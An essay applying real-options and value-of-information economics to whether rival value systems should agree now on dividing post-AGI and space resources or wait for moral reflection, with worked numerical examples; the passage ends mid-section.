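# Committing now or waiting to divide future resources when the chance to divide may expire: a real-options analysis

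## The choice between dividing the future now and waiting

Advanced artificial intelligence may open up far more wealth than people control today, including the energy and raw materials of space. Groups with different values would use that wealth differently. They could agree now on the share each will get, or wait until they understand ethics and the world better. But while they wait, one group may grow strong enough that it no longer needs anyone's agreement. Real-options analysis, the economic theory of when to take an irreversible step, fits this problem fairly well.

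A *value system* is a set of views about what is worth promoting. A person, group or state can hold one, and an undecided person can give several of them some credence (a degree of belief between 0% and 100%). A *division agreement* is a binding commitment that gives each value system a share of future resources. The parties can *commit* by making such an agreement now, or *defer* by keeping the choice open for later. The *window* is the period during which they can still make an agreement.

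### What there is to divide, and why a division might last

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) describe how vast the resources to be divided could be. They consider a period in which AI speeds up research so much that a century of progress might fit into a decade. Incomes on Earth could rise a great deal, but most of the resources are in space. Capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output, and turning a tenth of that into useful work, would raise human energy use more than a billionfold. They estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are within reach, each with around 100 billion stars. Sending a one-kilogram probe towards each of those galaxies at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute.

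The claimants could be states, companies, coalitions or individuals. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a pact between the United States and China, in which each promises to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it develops superintelligence first.

Political settlements have usually not lasted, because the people who made them died, their successors wanted other things, or rivals overturned them. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, could remove these causes of change. A dominant government could build an AGI whose goal is to enforce a particular constitution and give it authority over the army and police. The government could keep copies of the AGI in several places and periodically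 reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Two countries could do the same with a treaty, provided each could verify that the other's military AI obeyed it. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) estimate that such institutions could pursue fixed goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Distance might have a similar effect. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first can keep it. This argument is more speculative. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a defender could surround a system with dust that would destroy any attacker arriving near the speed of light, but they say they know of no standard treatment of the question. The treaty mechanism also has a gap, since it needs methods for reading an AI's goals from its internal workings that are reliable enough for rival armies to trust.

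A step is *irreversible* when nobody can later undo it without unacceptable losses. MacAskill's concept of lock-in is a little wider, because it also covers arrangements that the people in power could change but predictably won't. A division agreement might be irreversible in either sense, and so might a takeover by one party that never agreed to divide anything.

### Rival parties, and one undecided person

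The choice between dividing the future now and waiting can describe two different problems. In the first, several parties bargain, and each is sure of its own values. Suppose two sisters know that their aunt has left her house to one of them, but neither knows which. Each would rather have half than an even chance of getting nothing, so they can sign an agreement today to split the proceeds. Once they learn who inherits the house, the heir has no selfish reason to sign. The split they can reach depends on each sister's *leverage*, which is what she could obtain because of her options without a deal.

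The other problem arises for one decision-maker who does not know which moral theory is right. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe Jane, who intends to give away her fortune. On one theory she takes seriously, she should fund deworming pills for distant children; on another, she should support local soup kitchens. They think she should follow a rule they call Proportionality, which says that a person with x% credence in a theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends.

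Many people find this obvious, yet the leading rules for moral uncertainty do not support it. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, works through a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If she simply follows her favourite theory, everything goes to health. The most popular rule in the philosophical literature is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each option on every theory and averaging the scores by credence. Suppose each theory counts a dollar to its preferred cause as doing five times as much good as a dollar to the other, and let h be the percentage that goes to health:

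- On the health theory, the donation scores 5h + (100 − h).
- On the future theory, it scores h + 5(100 − h).
- The average, weighted 60 to 40, is 260 + 0.8h, which is highest when h is 100.

Health again receives everything, and would even if the donor's credence in the health theory were only 51%. This result depends heavily on the straight-line scores. If each theory's score were instead the logarithm of the money its own cause received, the average would be 0.6 ln h + 0.4 ln(100 − h), which peaks at h = 60, the proportional split. Lloyd treats any such agreement between the two rules as a coincidence, but much of the practical dispute seems to depend on how quickly returns diminish under each theory.

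Defenders of proportionality admit that it has limits. It gives no guidance when the options can't be divided, as when someone must either push a man in front of a trolley or leave him alone. It also fails when the two halves of a split cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who is torn between a theory on which more happy people make the world better and one on which it is wrong to create people at all. If she spends half her money on fertility treatment and half on contraception, nothing changes, although malaria nets would be better than doing nothing on both theories. They suggest imagining a representative for each theory and asking what the representatives would agree on. The first limit hardly matters for cosmic resources, because galaxies are easy to divide. The second might matter a lot, since people with one value system could fill their share with beings that, according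 to another, should never exist.

The imagined representatives make an undecided person's choice resemble a negotiation, but only in part. Lloyd quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who point out that theories bargain only metaphorically. There need be no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. If rival states fail to agree, they race, and one may win. Waiting therefore has different effects in the two cases. An undecided person who waits may benefit by learning which theory deserves more credence, though she may also lose control of the resources before she uses them. Rival states that wait may learn who is going to win, and that knowledge can destroy the deal.

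### The received case for delay

Most writers on the long-term future have favoured waiting. A recent example is MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026). Each generation has produced utopias that its descendants found repellent, and MacAskill sees no reason to expect better from the present one. He therefore argues that society should aim for a good intermediate position, in which many futures are still possible and people can reflect on their values. He compares society to a teenager who has no idea what career to choose but can see that a good education will keep options open.

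MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord promoted an older form of the idea, the "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe, then works out what is worth doing before it does anything permanent. *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage in which Ord describes a species past the danger and free to take its time. Proposals for the length of the reflection range from centuries to a million years. MacAskill (2026) explains in a footnote to *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that he now thinks superintelligent help could make it much shorter.

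Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying large-scale space settlement, restricting claims on resources beyond Earth, and making major new laws temporary where nobody is yet wise enough to choose well. If moral understanding is likely to improve, a permanent division made today would fix everyone's share based on beliefs that better-informed people might reject.

The economist Robin Hanson criticized the idea of a long reflection in a reply titled *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*. In the comments on MacAskill's essay, Wei Dai doubts that most people have the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the idea, presents a more structural criticism. On this view, making humanity safe would probably require large, irreversible decisions about global government and space, which reflection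 was supposed to inform, so the reflection could not begin with every option still open.

### Deals that need uncertainty

Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, March 2026) challenges the received view in a different way, arguing that some deals benefit every party only while nobody knows how things will turn out. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but no insurer will sell one afterwards. Waiting for more information, as the received view recommends, removes the uncertainty that made the deal possible. Forethought's short summary of the argument, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, concludes that such deals happen "early, or never".

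An example from Moorhouse's appendix shows where the gain comes from. Two parties face two equally likely outcomes. In one, the first party gets 100 units of resources and the second gets 25, and in the other the amounts are reversed. Each party values resources by their square root, a simple way to represent extra units mattering less the more a party has. The gamble is therefore worth (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 to each of them. Its *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount that a party values as highly as the gamble, is 56.25 units, because the square root of 56.25 is 7.5. If the parties agree beforehand to pool everything and split it equally, each gets a sure 62.5 units, which both prefer to the gamble. But once they know which outcome has occurred, the party holding 100 would have to give up 37.5 units and get nothing in return.

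Outcomes could be far more extreme between great powers, because one might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to take control of nearly all future resources. As long as the United States and China are both unsure who might gain one, each may prefer a guaranteed share to the race. MacAskill and Moorhouse made the same point in 2025, claiming that a sure 20% of power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of all of it. This holds only for parties that dislike risk on such a scale. A ruler or movement that valued every extra galaxy as much as the first would be indifferent between the sure share and the gamble.

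Moorhouse also considers deals between individuals. Some concern how rich the world will become, and others concern moral questions. For example, a person who would care much more about having resources if moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts) were true could contract with someone whose motivation does not depend on it. An AI system trusted by both would judge the answer later. Moral reflection can end the chance to make such a contract by removing the uncertainty it depends on. A deal between states over shares depends instead on uncertainty about power, so it could in principle remain possible however much the states learned about morality, as long as neither pulled ahead. Waiting in order to reflect therefore threatens some deals more than others.

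Moorhouse tentatively concludes that deals between major powers look the most promising but also the hardest to achieve, and that people may sign agreements and later see that the reasoning behind them was flawed even by the standards of the day. A reader of the summary worried that powerful parties have often broken earlier promises. If they would do so here too, signing early secures very little. The essay that recommends delaying space settlement also recommends that the United States make credible commitments to share power after superintelligence, so the tension between waiting and committing early exists within the work of one small group of researchers.

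### The likeness to an investment

A firm deciding when to build a factory faces a similar choice. The standard example comes from Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990). A factory costs $800, has no resale value, and makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a 10% interest rate the factory is worth $1,100, so building today brings an expected gain of $300. Under the usual business-school rule, the firm should build.

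A firm can do better by waiting a year. If the price rises, it pays $800 for a factory worth $1,650 and gains $850. If the price falls, it builds nothing. Half of $850, discounted by one year, is $386, which beats $300 even though the firm has given up a year's sales. Before it builds, the firm holds an *option*, which is the right to take a step later without the duty to do so. Building uses up the option, so the option's value is part of the true cost of building.

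Committing to a division resembles building the factory, and moral or factual learning resembles the change in price. Pindyck also says that the argument for waiting weakens when, for example, a mineral lease is about to run out or a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. If the firm's choice is between today and never, it should build today. For division agreements, the corresponding risk is the *expiry hazard*, the chance per period that the window closes before the parties agree. The received view is mostly about what people may learn by waiting, while Moorhouse's challenge is largely about this hazard.

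The comparison with Pindyck's firm fails in two places. First, no market price can be used to value waiting. Pindyck can value the firm's option by combining it with a short sale of widgets (a bet that their price will fall), sized so that the combined holding is worth the same whether the price goes up or down. That method works only if widgets, or something that moves with them, are traded, and nobody trades an asset whose price follows the truth of a moral theory. Second, there may be no common unit of value. Without a suitable traded asset, Pindyck estimates the expected value of each strategy and picks the best, but the firm can still measure that value in dollars. Kaczmarek and colleagues observe that gamblers at a casino can measure every outcome in money, while rival moral theories may share no scale at all. Any number for the value of waiting to divide the future therefore depends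 on someone's credences, and usually also on a contestable choice about how to compare the theories.

Second, the decision-maker's values may change, whereas the firm will still want profit next year. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's account of transformative experience, on which some experiences teach a person what she could not have known beforehand, and some change what she cares about. A state or a person that waits through an intelligence explosion could undergo both. Some of the change would come from good arguments and new evidence. Some might come from persuasive AI systems, or from people deliberately editing their own preferences, a possibility that MacAskill takes seriously. Only the good arguments and new evidence count as *moral information*, meaning anything that *should* change one's credence in a basic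 moral claim. An estimate that treats every later change of mind as learning will overstate the value of waiting.

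## What waiting is worth when the chance to divide cannot expire

Suppose for now that the parties can agree on a division in any later year, on terms as good as today's. Committing now still loses some value, because a binding agreement can't reflect what they learn later. Economists first worked out how to measure that loss while studying forests.

### Why a worthwhile step can be worth delaying

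Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how planners should treat projects whose environmental costs are uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both found that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will take irreversible steps too often.

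Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, gives a short version of the argument, in which a planner can clear a forest now or next period. Clearing it now brings a known net benefit, B, but the planner won't learn until next period whether cleared land does harm, H, or brings a further gain. If the land could turn back into forest at no cost, the planner should clear it today whenever B is positive. If clearing is permanent, a planner who waits can still clear the forest after good news and get the later gain, but can avoid the harm by leaving the forest standing after bad news. Clearing today is therefore right only if B is larger than pH/(1 + r), where p is the probability of harm and r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less.

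This can reverse a decision, as in the following invented example. Suppose clearing brings 10 today and then, with equal chance, a loss of 30 or a gain of 40, with no discounting. Clearing today has an expected value of 10 − 15 + 20 = 15, so a planner who had to choose between now and never should clear. A planner who waits gives up the 10, clears only after good news, and expects 20, so waiting is better by 5.

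The argument does not require the planner to dislike risk, as Dasgupta points out. Waiting is better on average because it lets the planner avoid the bad outcome without missing the good one.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give rough estimates for a partly hypothetical case. A wild relative of corn grows in a remote mountain region of Mexico, and breeders might use it to produce corn that regrows every year. In their model, the expected future benefits are $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. Even so, the prospect of learning more about the plant is worth $0.328 billion, so development should go ahead only if its benefits in the current period exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

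Their proof assumes that the planner learns equally fast whether or not the land is developed. This is reasonable for corn, since the knowledge comes from plant research, but it may not be for rival states, which might reflect much better after a settlement than during a race. A binding settlement would leave them unable to use most of what they then learned about how to divide resources, so an estimate of the value of waiting should count only what they would learn while still rivals.

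The 1974 result holds for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in a straight line with the size of the project, but whether it holds more widely is disputed, as Narain, Hanemann and Fisher explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002). Epstein argued in 1980 that it often fails when people can choose how much to invest and benefits follow a curve. Gollier, Jullien and Treich later tied the result to how strongly the decision-maker dislikes risk. Narain and colleagues reply that conditions earlier writers thought necessary are only sufficient, and that the remaining exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. Deciding whether to bind all future resources now is an all-or-nothing choice, so the original result covers it. When the choice is how large a part to bind now, the prospect of learning more might not always favour committing less.

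### Separating the value of learning from the value of being able to act later

A planner who waits gains the chance to learn, and also keeps the chance to act at all. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates these with a two-period model. The decision-maker either acts in the first period, which settles the matter, or waits. All uncertainty disappears between the periods, and a decision-maker who waited then chooses whether to act. Traeger compares three values of *not* acting today:

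- Vn is the value if the choice is now or never, so that not acting today means never acting.
- Vp is the value if the decision-maker can act in the second period but expects to learn nothing before then.
- Vl is the value if the decision-maker can act in the second period and expects to learn the truth first.

Acting today has the same value in every case, because it leaves no later choice to improve. Call that value V1. The ordinary *net present value* (NPV) of acting is V1 − Vn. The *simple option value* (SOV) is Vp − Vn, which is what it is worth to still be able to act later, even if nothing is learned. The *quasi-option value* (QOV) is Vl − Vp, the value of learning before the decision, given that one waits. Traeger's rule is to act now only if

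NPV > QOV + SOV.

The proof takes one line. Acting now is better when V1 is greater than Vl, and subtracting Vn from both sides gives the rule.

In Pindyck's widget factory example, building today has an NPV of $300. If the firm waited a year but learned nothing, it would still build, so the SOV is $300 discounted by a year, or $273. Learning the price first raises the value of waiting to $386, so the QOV is about $114. The SOV and QOV add up to $386 (after rounding), which is more than the NPV, so the firm should wait.

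A firm could easily leave out the SOV, compare the $300 only with the $114 from learning, and mistakenly build today. That comparison would be right only if postponing the factory meant losing the chance to build it.

QOV can't be negative in this model, since a decision-maker can ignore what she learns. I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list the conditions it needs, including that information is free and that one's own acts don't change the probabilities of the possible states of the world. They prove a similar theorem for people who pause to work out their values in more detail, though it doesn't cover experiences that replace those values. Good's guarantee can also fail when other people react to the information, and a rival that learns it is going to win may well react.

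### The Dixit-Pindyck option value

Investment economists usually use "option value" differently. In their 1994 textbook, Dixit and Pindyck compare the best a firm can do when it may wait and learn with the best it can do when it must choose between investing now and never investing. In Traeger's notation, the difference is the larger of V1 and Vl minus the larger of V1 and Vn. For the factory, it is $386 − $300 = $86.

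The $114 is the value that learning adds if the firm has already decided to wait, and the $86 is the firm's overall gain from being allowed to wait. They differ because waiting delays the profits, which costs the firm $27, and only the Dixit-Pindyck figure is net of that cost.

The difference between the QOV and the Dixit-Pindyck value is larger when acting now is best. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and then pays 4 or nothing, with equal chance, so its NPV is 1. If a period's delay shrinks all values by 10%, the SOV is 0.9 and the QOV is 0.45. Their sum, 1.35, exceeds the NPV, so waiting is better. If delay shrinks values by 40%, the SOV is 0.6 and the QOV is 0.3. Their sum, 0.9, is below the NPV, so the decision-maker should act at once. The Dixit-Pindyck value is then zero because the right to wait adds nothing, but the QOV is still 0.3 because someone who did wait would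 benefit from learning.

There is some disagreement about which measure is more useful. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) restates both in terms of financial options and concludes that QOV has only limited use in applied work. Traeger agrees that the Dixit-Pindyck value is simpler as a decision rule, but thinks that QOV and SOV show the trade-off better. Traeger's approach seems more helpful for division agreements, because moral progress affects only the QOV, while the SOV depends on whether the parties will still be able to agree. People who disagree about when to commit may disagree about only one of these.

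### The two-view example

In an invented example, a decision-maker gives moral view A a credence of 60% and a rival view B a credence of 40%. Exactly one of them is true. Supporters of the two views will fight over all future resources unless she settles a division first. Resources that go to the true view have a value equal to the square root of its share, so a quarter of the resources achieves half of the possible value. Resources that go to the false view are worth nothing.

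If A receives a share x, the expected value is 0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x). This is highest when x/(1 − x) equals (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25, which gives A about 69% and B about 31%. This split is worth 0.72. If the sides never agree, each is equally likely to take everything, whichever view is true. The true view then gets everything half the time, so never agreeing is worth 0.50.

| Course of action | Result | Expected value |
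|---|---|---|
| Never agree | Either side takes all, with equal chance | 0.50 |
| Back A alone now | A gets everything | 0.60 |
| Commit to the best split now | A gets 69%, B gets 31% | 0.72 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then split | A gets 69%, B gets 31% | 0.72 |
| Wait, learn which view is true, then decide | The true view gets everything | 1.00 |

The exact split matters little, and far less than whether there is an agreement at all. An equal division is worth 0.71, and a 60/40 division that matches her credences is worth almost exactly as much as the best division.

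The net value of committing now is 0.72 − 0.50 = 0.22. The SOV is also 0.22, because she could make the same agreement later and lose nothing by the delay. The QOV is 1.00 − 0.72 = 0.28. She should wait, because the QOV and SOV add up to 0.50, well above the 0.22 from committing now. The Dixit-Pindyck value equals the QOV here, at 0.28, because she loses nothing by waiting.

This result depends heavily on the generous assumptions that she learns the whole truth, waiting loses no value, the chance to divide never expires, and supporters of the losing view accept getting nothing. If she learned nothing, waiting and committing would tie at 0.72. When waiting loses no value and the chance to divide cannot expire, even a little moral learning makes waiting better. How people could gain moral knowledge, and how much, is a separate question.

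The case for dividing also depends on the square root. If value instead rose linearly with the true view's share, a division would be worth 0.4 + 0.2x. Backing A alone would then be worth 0.60, more than any split, and the 69/31 division would be worth only 0.54. The donor who maximised expected choiceworthiness likewise gave everything to health.

Waiting has an even larger advantage in the straight-line case. The best she can do today is now 0.60, so the QOV rises from 0.28 to 0.40. Splitting insures her against being wrong, and knowledge removes the need for that insurance. With straight-line returns she gains nothing from the insurance, so she gains more from learning. The strongly diminishing returns that make a division attractive therefore also reduce the value of learning before making one.

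How quickly returns diminish is therefore about as important as how much she expects to learn. Environmental economists found something similar in a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, which the OECD describes in *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis. Uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of giving up the chance to learn was more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. Two studies are too few to support a general rule about how much the chance to learn is worth.

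Learning is worth most when the decision-maker is most undecided. With square-root values, the best split at credence p in view A is worth √(p² + (1 − p)²), so the QOV of full knowledge is 0.29 at even credence and 0.09 at 90%. With straight-line values, the figures are 0.50 and 0.10.

Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003), in *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, found a related pattern for an investor choosing between a small project and a large one, such as a gas plant and a nuclear plant. Near the electricity price at which the two look equally good, the investor should wait, even at some prices where they would build at once if either plant were the only one on offer.

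### How far benefits must exceed costs

In the two-period model, all the news arrives at once. In practice it would arrive gradually, and the decision-maker would need to know when to stop waiting. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, derive the standard answer. They assume that a project's cost is fixed, that the option to invest lasts forever, and that the project's benefit follows geometric Brownian motion, which means it moves at random and each percentage change is independent of the last. The benefit grows at an average rate a, and its volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change, is s.

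The best policy is to wait until the benefit reaches some level C and then act. Acting at C brings a gain of C minus the cost, F. But if the benefit today is only V, that gain lies at some unknown time in the future, and on average discounting multiplies it by (V/C)^e. The number e is the root above 1 of

½s²e(e − 1) + ae = r,

where r is the discount rate. The plan is therefore worth (C − F)(V/C)^e today. A higher C means a larger gain that comes later, and the best compromise is

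C/F = e/(e − 1).

With a volatility of 20% a year (about the figure McDonald and Siegel give for the stock market), no average growth, and a discount rate of 4%, the equation becomes 0.02e(e − 1) = 0.04, so e = 2. The benefit must reach twice the cost before acting is better than waiting, so the *irreversibility premium*, the margin by which the benefit must exceed the cost, is 100%. A project that only just breaks even today is still worth a quarter of its cost, because the eventual gain equals the cost and today's value is (½)² of that gain.

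The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. With the other numbers unchanged, a volatility of 10% lowers it to 1.4, and a volatility of 40% raises it to 3.7. McDonald and Siegel calculate that, with a variance of 0.02 and a discount rate of 2%, the threshold falls from 2 to about 1.2 if the benefit is expected to shrink by 5% a year, and to 1.04 if the expected decline is 25% a year.

The discount rate matters most for writers on the long-term future, many of whom think that a benefit should not count for less merely because it comes later. In this model, when average growth is zero, discounting is the only disadvantage of waiting. At a volatility of 20%, cutting the discount rate from 4% to 1% raises the threshold from 2 to 3.7, and cutting it to 0.1% raises the threshold to about 22. As the rate approaches zero, the threshold grows without limit, so a perfectly patient decision-maker whose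 option could never expire would always keep waiting. This seems to be a limit of the model more than a good argument for endless delay, since the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the option lasts forever.

Waiting for the threshold can also mean never acting. If the benefit has no average growth and starts equal to the cost, the chance that it *ever* reaches twice the cost is only one half. Waiting is still reasonable for a firm, which loses little by passing up a project that never became very profitable. Parties who wait for a clearly better moment to divide the future could similarly never divide it, even if the chance to do so never expired.

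### What the threshold means for a division agreement

McDonald and Siegel intended their rule to cover public decisions as well as those of firms. Their opening example is a canal through Everglades National Park. The benefit is the value of the canal, and the cost includes both construction and lost recreation.

For a division agreement, the benefit is the expected value of the shares it would secure, given the decision-maker's current beliefs. The cost is the value of the no-deal future she gives up, plus the resources needed to negotiate and enforce the agreement. The cost excludes the chance to make a better-informed agreement later, because the threshold already accounts for it. In the two-view example, the benefit is 0.72 and the cost is 0.50, a ratio of 1.44. This is below the threshold of 2 calculated earlier, so she should wait. If volatility were below about 10% a year, the threshold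 would be below 1.44 and she should commit.

McDonald and Siegel also solve a version in which the cost moves at random, and the volatility that matters is that of the *ratio* of benefit to cost. Suppose nobody knows how much wealth AI will create. If the total doubles, the value of the guaranteed shares and the value of the no-deal gamble both rise by the same proportion (with square-root values, by a factor of 1.41). The ratio does not change, so uncertainty about the size of the total, a common reason for delay, is no reason to wait. News about which moral view is true or who would win without a deal does change the ratio.

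However, the two-view example also shows a serious problem with borrowing the formula. McDonald and Siegel's benefit can rise without limit, but hers is capped because a credence can't go above 100%. Even complete certainty about morality would raise the benefit only to 1.00, which is twice the cost. She would therefore wait until she had no doubt left if the threshold were 2, and she would never commit if it were any higher.

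*Acquisition of Project-Specific Assets with Bayesian Updating* (Kwon and Lippman, 2010) uses a random process that suits beliefs better. It models a firm running a pilot project, as the steelmaker Nucor did in 1989 with a new casting method. The project is either good or bad, and the firm updates its credence P that the project is good as noisy profits come in. The size of the random changes in P is proportional to P(1 − P), so the credence moves most when the firm is undecided and hardly at all when it is nearly sure. On average P does not change, because a firm that expected to become more confident should already be more confident. The best policy is to expand if P rises to an upper threshold and abandon the project if P falls to a lower one.

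In McDonald and Siegel's model, higher volatility makes waiting more valuable. In Kwon and Lippman's, noisier profits make waiting less valuable because the firm learns more slowly. The thresholds move closer together, so the firm should decide on weaker evidence. It may end up deciding sooner or later, because it needs less evidence but gathers it more slowly. Similarly, deep moral confusion is a reason to wait only if it is likely to clear up. Two people with the same moral credences could therefore reasonably disagree about when to commit, because one expects philosophy to progress faster.

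A realistic model would need both kinds of movement, since beliefs about morality and the balance of power would change together. *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability* (2025) is a step toward such a model. Profits follow McDonald and Siegel's random process, but the investor has to learn their underlying growth rate. The best rule is still to invest once profits pass a threshold, but the threshold depends on the investor's current beliefs. This suggests that no single ratio, such as 2 to 1, would be the right point for everyone to commit to a division agreement.

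Pindyck says that without a traded asset to go by, no theory determines the correct discount rate unless one makes restrictive assumptions about people's attitudes to risk. Because the threshold rises sharply at low discount rates, an arbitrary choice of rate could decide whether to commit now or wait. McDonald and Siegel accept that a government can't sell a claim on the canal's benefits, and assume that it always knows their value from its analysts' best guess. The value of a division of galaxies would be much harder to guess.

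The parties also may not hold an option at all. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, repeats Adner and Levinthal's 2004 warning that a sequence of choices counts as a real option only if there is a credible right to choose later, a limit on the possible losses, and a meaningful decision still to make. States or movements that put off a division have no court-enforced right, such as a patent gives a company, to protect them against a rival that pulls ahead.

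## What moral reflection can add to a later division

In the two-view example, waiting was the better choice because the decision-maker was certain to learn which view is true. Nobody can count on learning that, so a more realistic estimate has to account for how much she would learn from reflection, how far she could trust what she learned, and whether anyone would act on it.

### What a moral answer is worth

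MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, value moral information the way a decision analyst values a weather forecast. They take the expected value of the decision a person would make with the information and subtract the expected value of the decision she would make without it.

In their main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. She measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in good health. She has two options:

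- Malaria nets produce one QALY for every $100, so the grant would produce 100,000 QALYs.
- Campaigns against caged egg farming spare 3,800 hens a year in a cage for every $100. She is 99% sure that this has no moral value. She has 1% credence that sparing one hen is worth a hundredth of a QALY.

If the 1% view is right, $100 spent on the campaigns does as much good as 38 QALYs, and the whole grant does as much as 3.8 million. But her credence in that view is so low that the expected value of spending the grant on the campaigns is only 38,000 QALYs, so on her present beliefs she should buy nets.

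If she could find out for certain whether the hens matter, there is a 99% chance that she would learn they don't, buy the nets as planned and gain nothing. There is a 1% chance that she would switch to the campaigns and gain 3.7 million QALYs. The expected gain is therefore 37,000 QALYs. Producing that many with nets would cost $3.7 million, so she should pay up to that amount for the answer, on top of the $10 million she already plans to spend. That is 27% of the combined $13.7 million. If she had only $10 million in total, she should be willing to spend up to $2.7 million of it on the answer.

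In another of their examples, Sophie can become a lawyer and help 22 relatives, or work for a charity and save 100 strangers. She is 95% confident that her family matters a hundred times more, and 5% confident that everyone matters equally. She should therefore be willing to spend just over sixteen of her forty working years studying ethics, if that would settle the question. That is the maximum, and a few years of study might teach her nearly as much. Sixteen years may also be too many if people do most of their good late in their careers. Both qualifications seem to apply to a society that postpones a division in order to think.

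### Unreliable answers

Moral philosophy does not deliver certainty, so MacAskill and colleagues also consider a case in which the foundation head consults the philosophical literature, which she believes is right about moral questions 90% of the time. The probability that the literature favours the hens is then 10.8%, the sum of a 0.9% chance that it does so correctly and a 9.9% chance that it does so mistakenly. If it does favour them, her credence that hens matter should be only 8.3% (0.9/10.8), but that is still enough to make the campaigns the better grant.

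| Reliability of the literature | Credence in the hens after a favourable answer | Worth of consulting it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | 2.9% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | 2.3% | nothing |

The campaigns beat the nets only if her credence is above about 2.6%. A literature that is right 70% of the time can't raise it that far, so she would buy nets whatever she read. The literature would have to be right more than about 73% of the time to change her choice.

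MacAskill and colleagues suggest judging how reliable reflection is by how often people who have studied ethics changed their minds, and how much difference the changes made. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that such changes might show overconfidence, with people swinging too far towards the latest argument. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this happens, but reply that overconfidence also makes people cling to views they should give up, and that people who study moral philosophy meet more arguments than those who do not. This reply establishes that students of ethics have more evidence, but it is less clear whether they weigh it well.

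Reflection is also worth more when new information would easily change a person's present credences. Askell (2017), in *The Moral Value of Information*, compares an untested coin with one that has landed heads in about half of a million throws. The chance of heads on the next throw is 50% for both, but five heads in a row should change one's mind only about the untested coin. Similarly, a person who arrived at credences of 60% and 40% in an afternoon has more to gain from reflection than one who reached the same numbers after decades of study. Most people's credences on questions such as the moral status of digital minds are probably closer to those about the untested coin.

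### Changing the shares

For a division agreement, reflection before signing is worth something only if it would change the shares. In the two-view example, let reflection settle the question with a probability of 0.3, and otherwise teach nothing. If it succeeds, the true view gets everything, which is worth 1. If it fails, the decision-maker makes the same 69/31 split she could have made at the start, worth 0.72. Waiting is therefore worth

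0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.72 = 0.80,

instead of the 1.00 it was worth when she was sure to learn the truth. The quasi-option value falls from 0.28 to 0.08. Waiting is still better than committing, but by a much smaller margin, and a modest cost of delay could cancel it.

Reflection might instead always give an answer, but sometimes a wrong one. If the answer is right 75% of the time, and she adjusts the split to match her new credences, waiting is again worth about 0.80. If it is right only 60% of the time, waiting is worth 0.73. Weak evidence still has a little value here because she can shift the division by a few percent. The same evidence would be useless to the foundation head, whose best grant is either all nets or all campaigns.

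These figures assume that somebody acts on the answer. MacAskill and colleagues make the same assumption in their formula. In their example, an ice-cream seller gains nothing from a weather forecast if he is too lazy to book a stall on sunny days. If there is only a 50% chance that the people in power would follow the answer, the value of waiting drops from 0.80 to 0.76.

The risk that they would ignore it probably depends on what reflection concludes. Of the 0.08 that reflection adds, about 0.05 comes from the chance of discovering that view B is true, even though B is less likely. B would otherwise receive only 31%, so that discovery would change the shares most. It would also take the most from A's supporters, who may well be the larger or stronger group. The foundation case is more extreme because all of the value comes from the 1% chance of an unwelcome surprise. Moral reflection seems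 to be most valuable when it reaches conclusions that powerful people have the most reason to reject.

### Whether people who reflect would agree

Reflection can help rival value systems settle their shares only if it brings them closer together, whereas an undecided person can use whatever she learns. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill writes that he has been surprised by how many people expect such convergence. Some think that even a world under a single ruler would have a good chance of turning out nearly as well as possible, because the ruler would eventually work out what is right.

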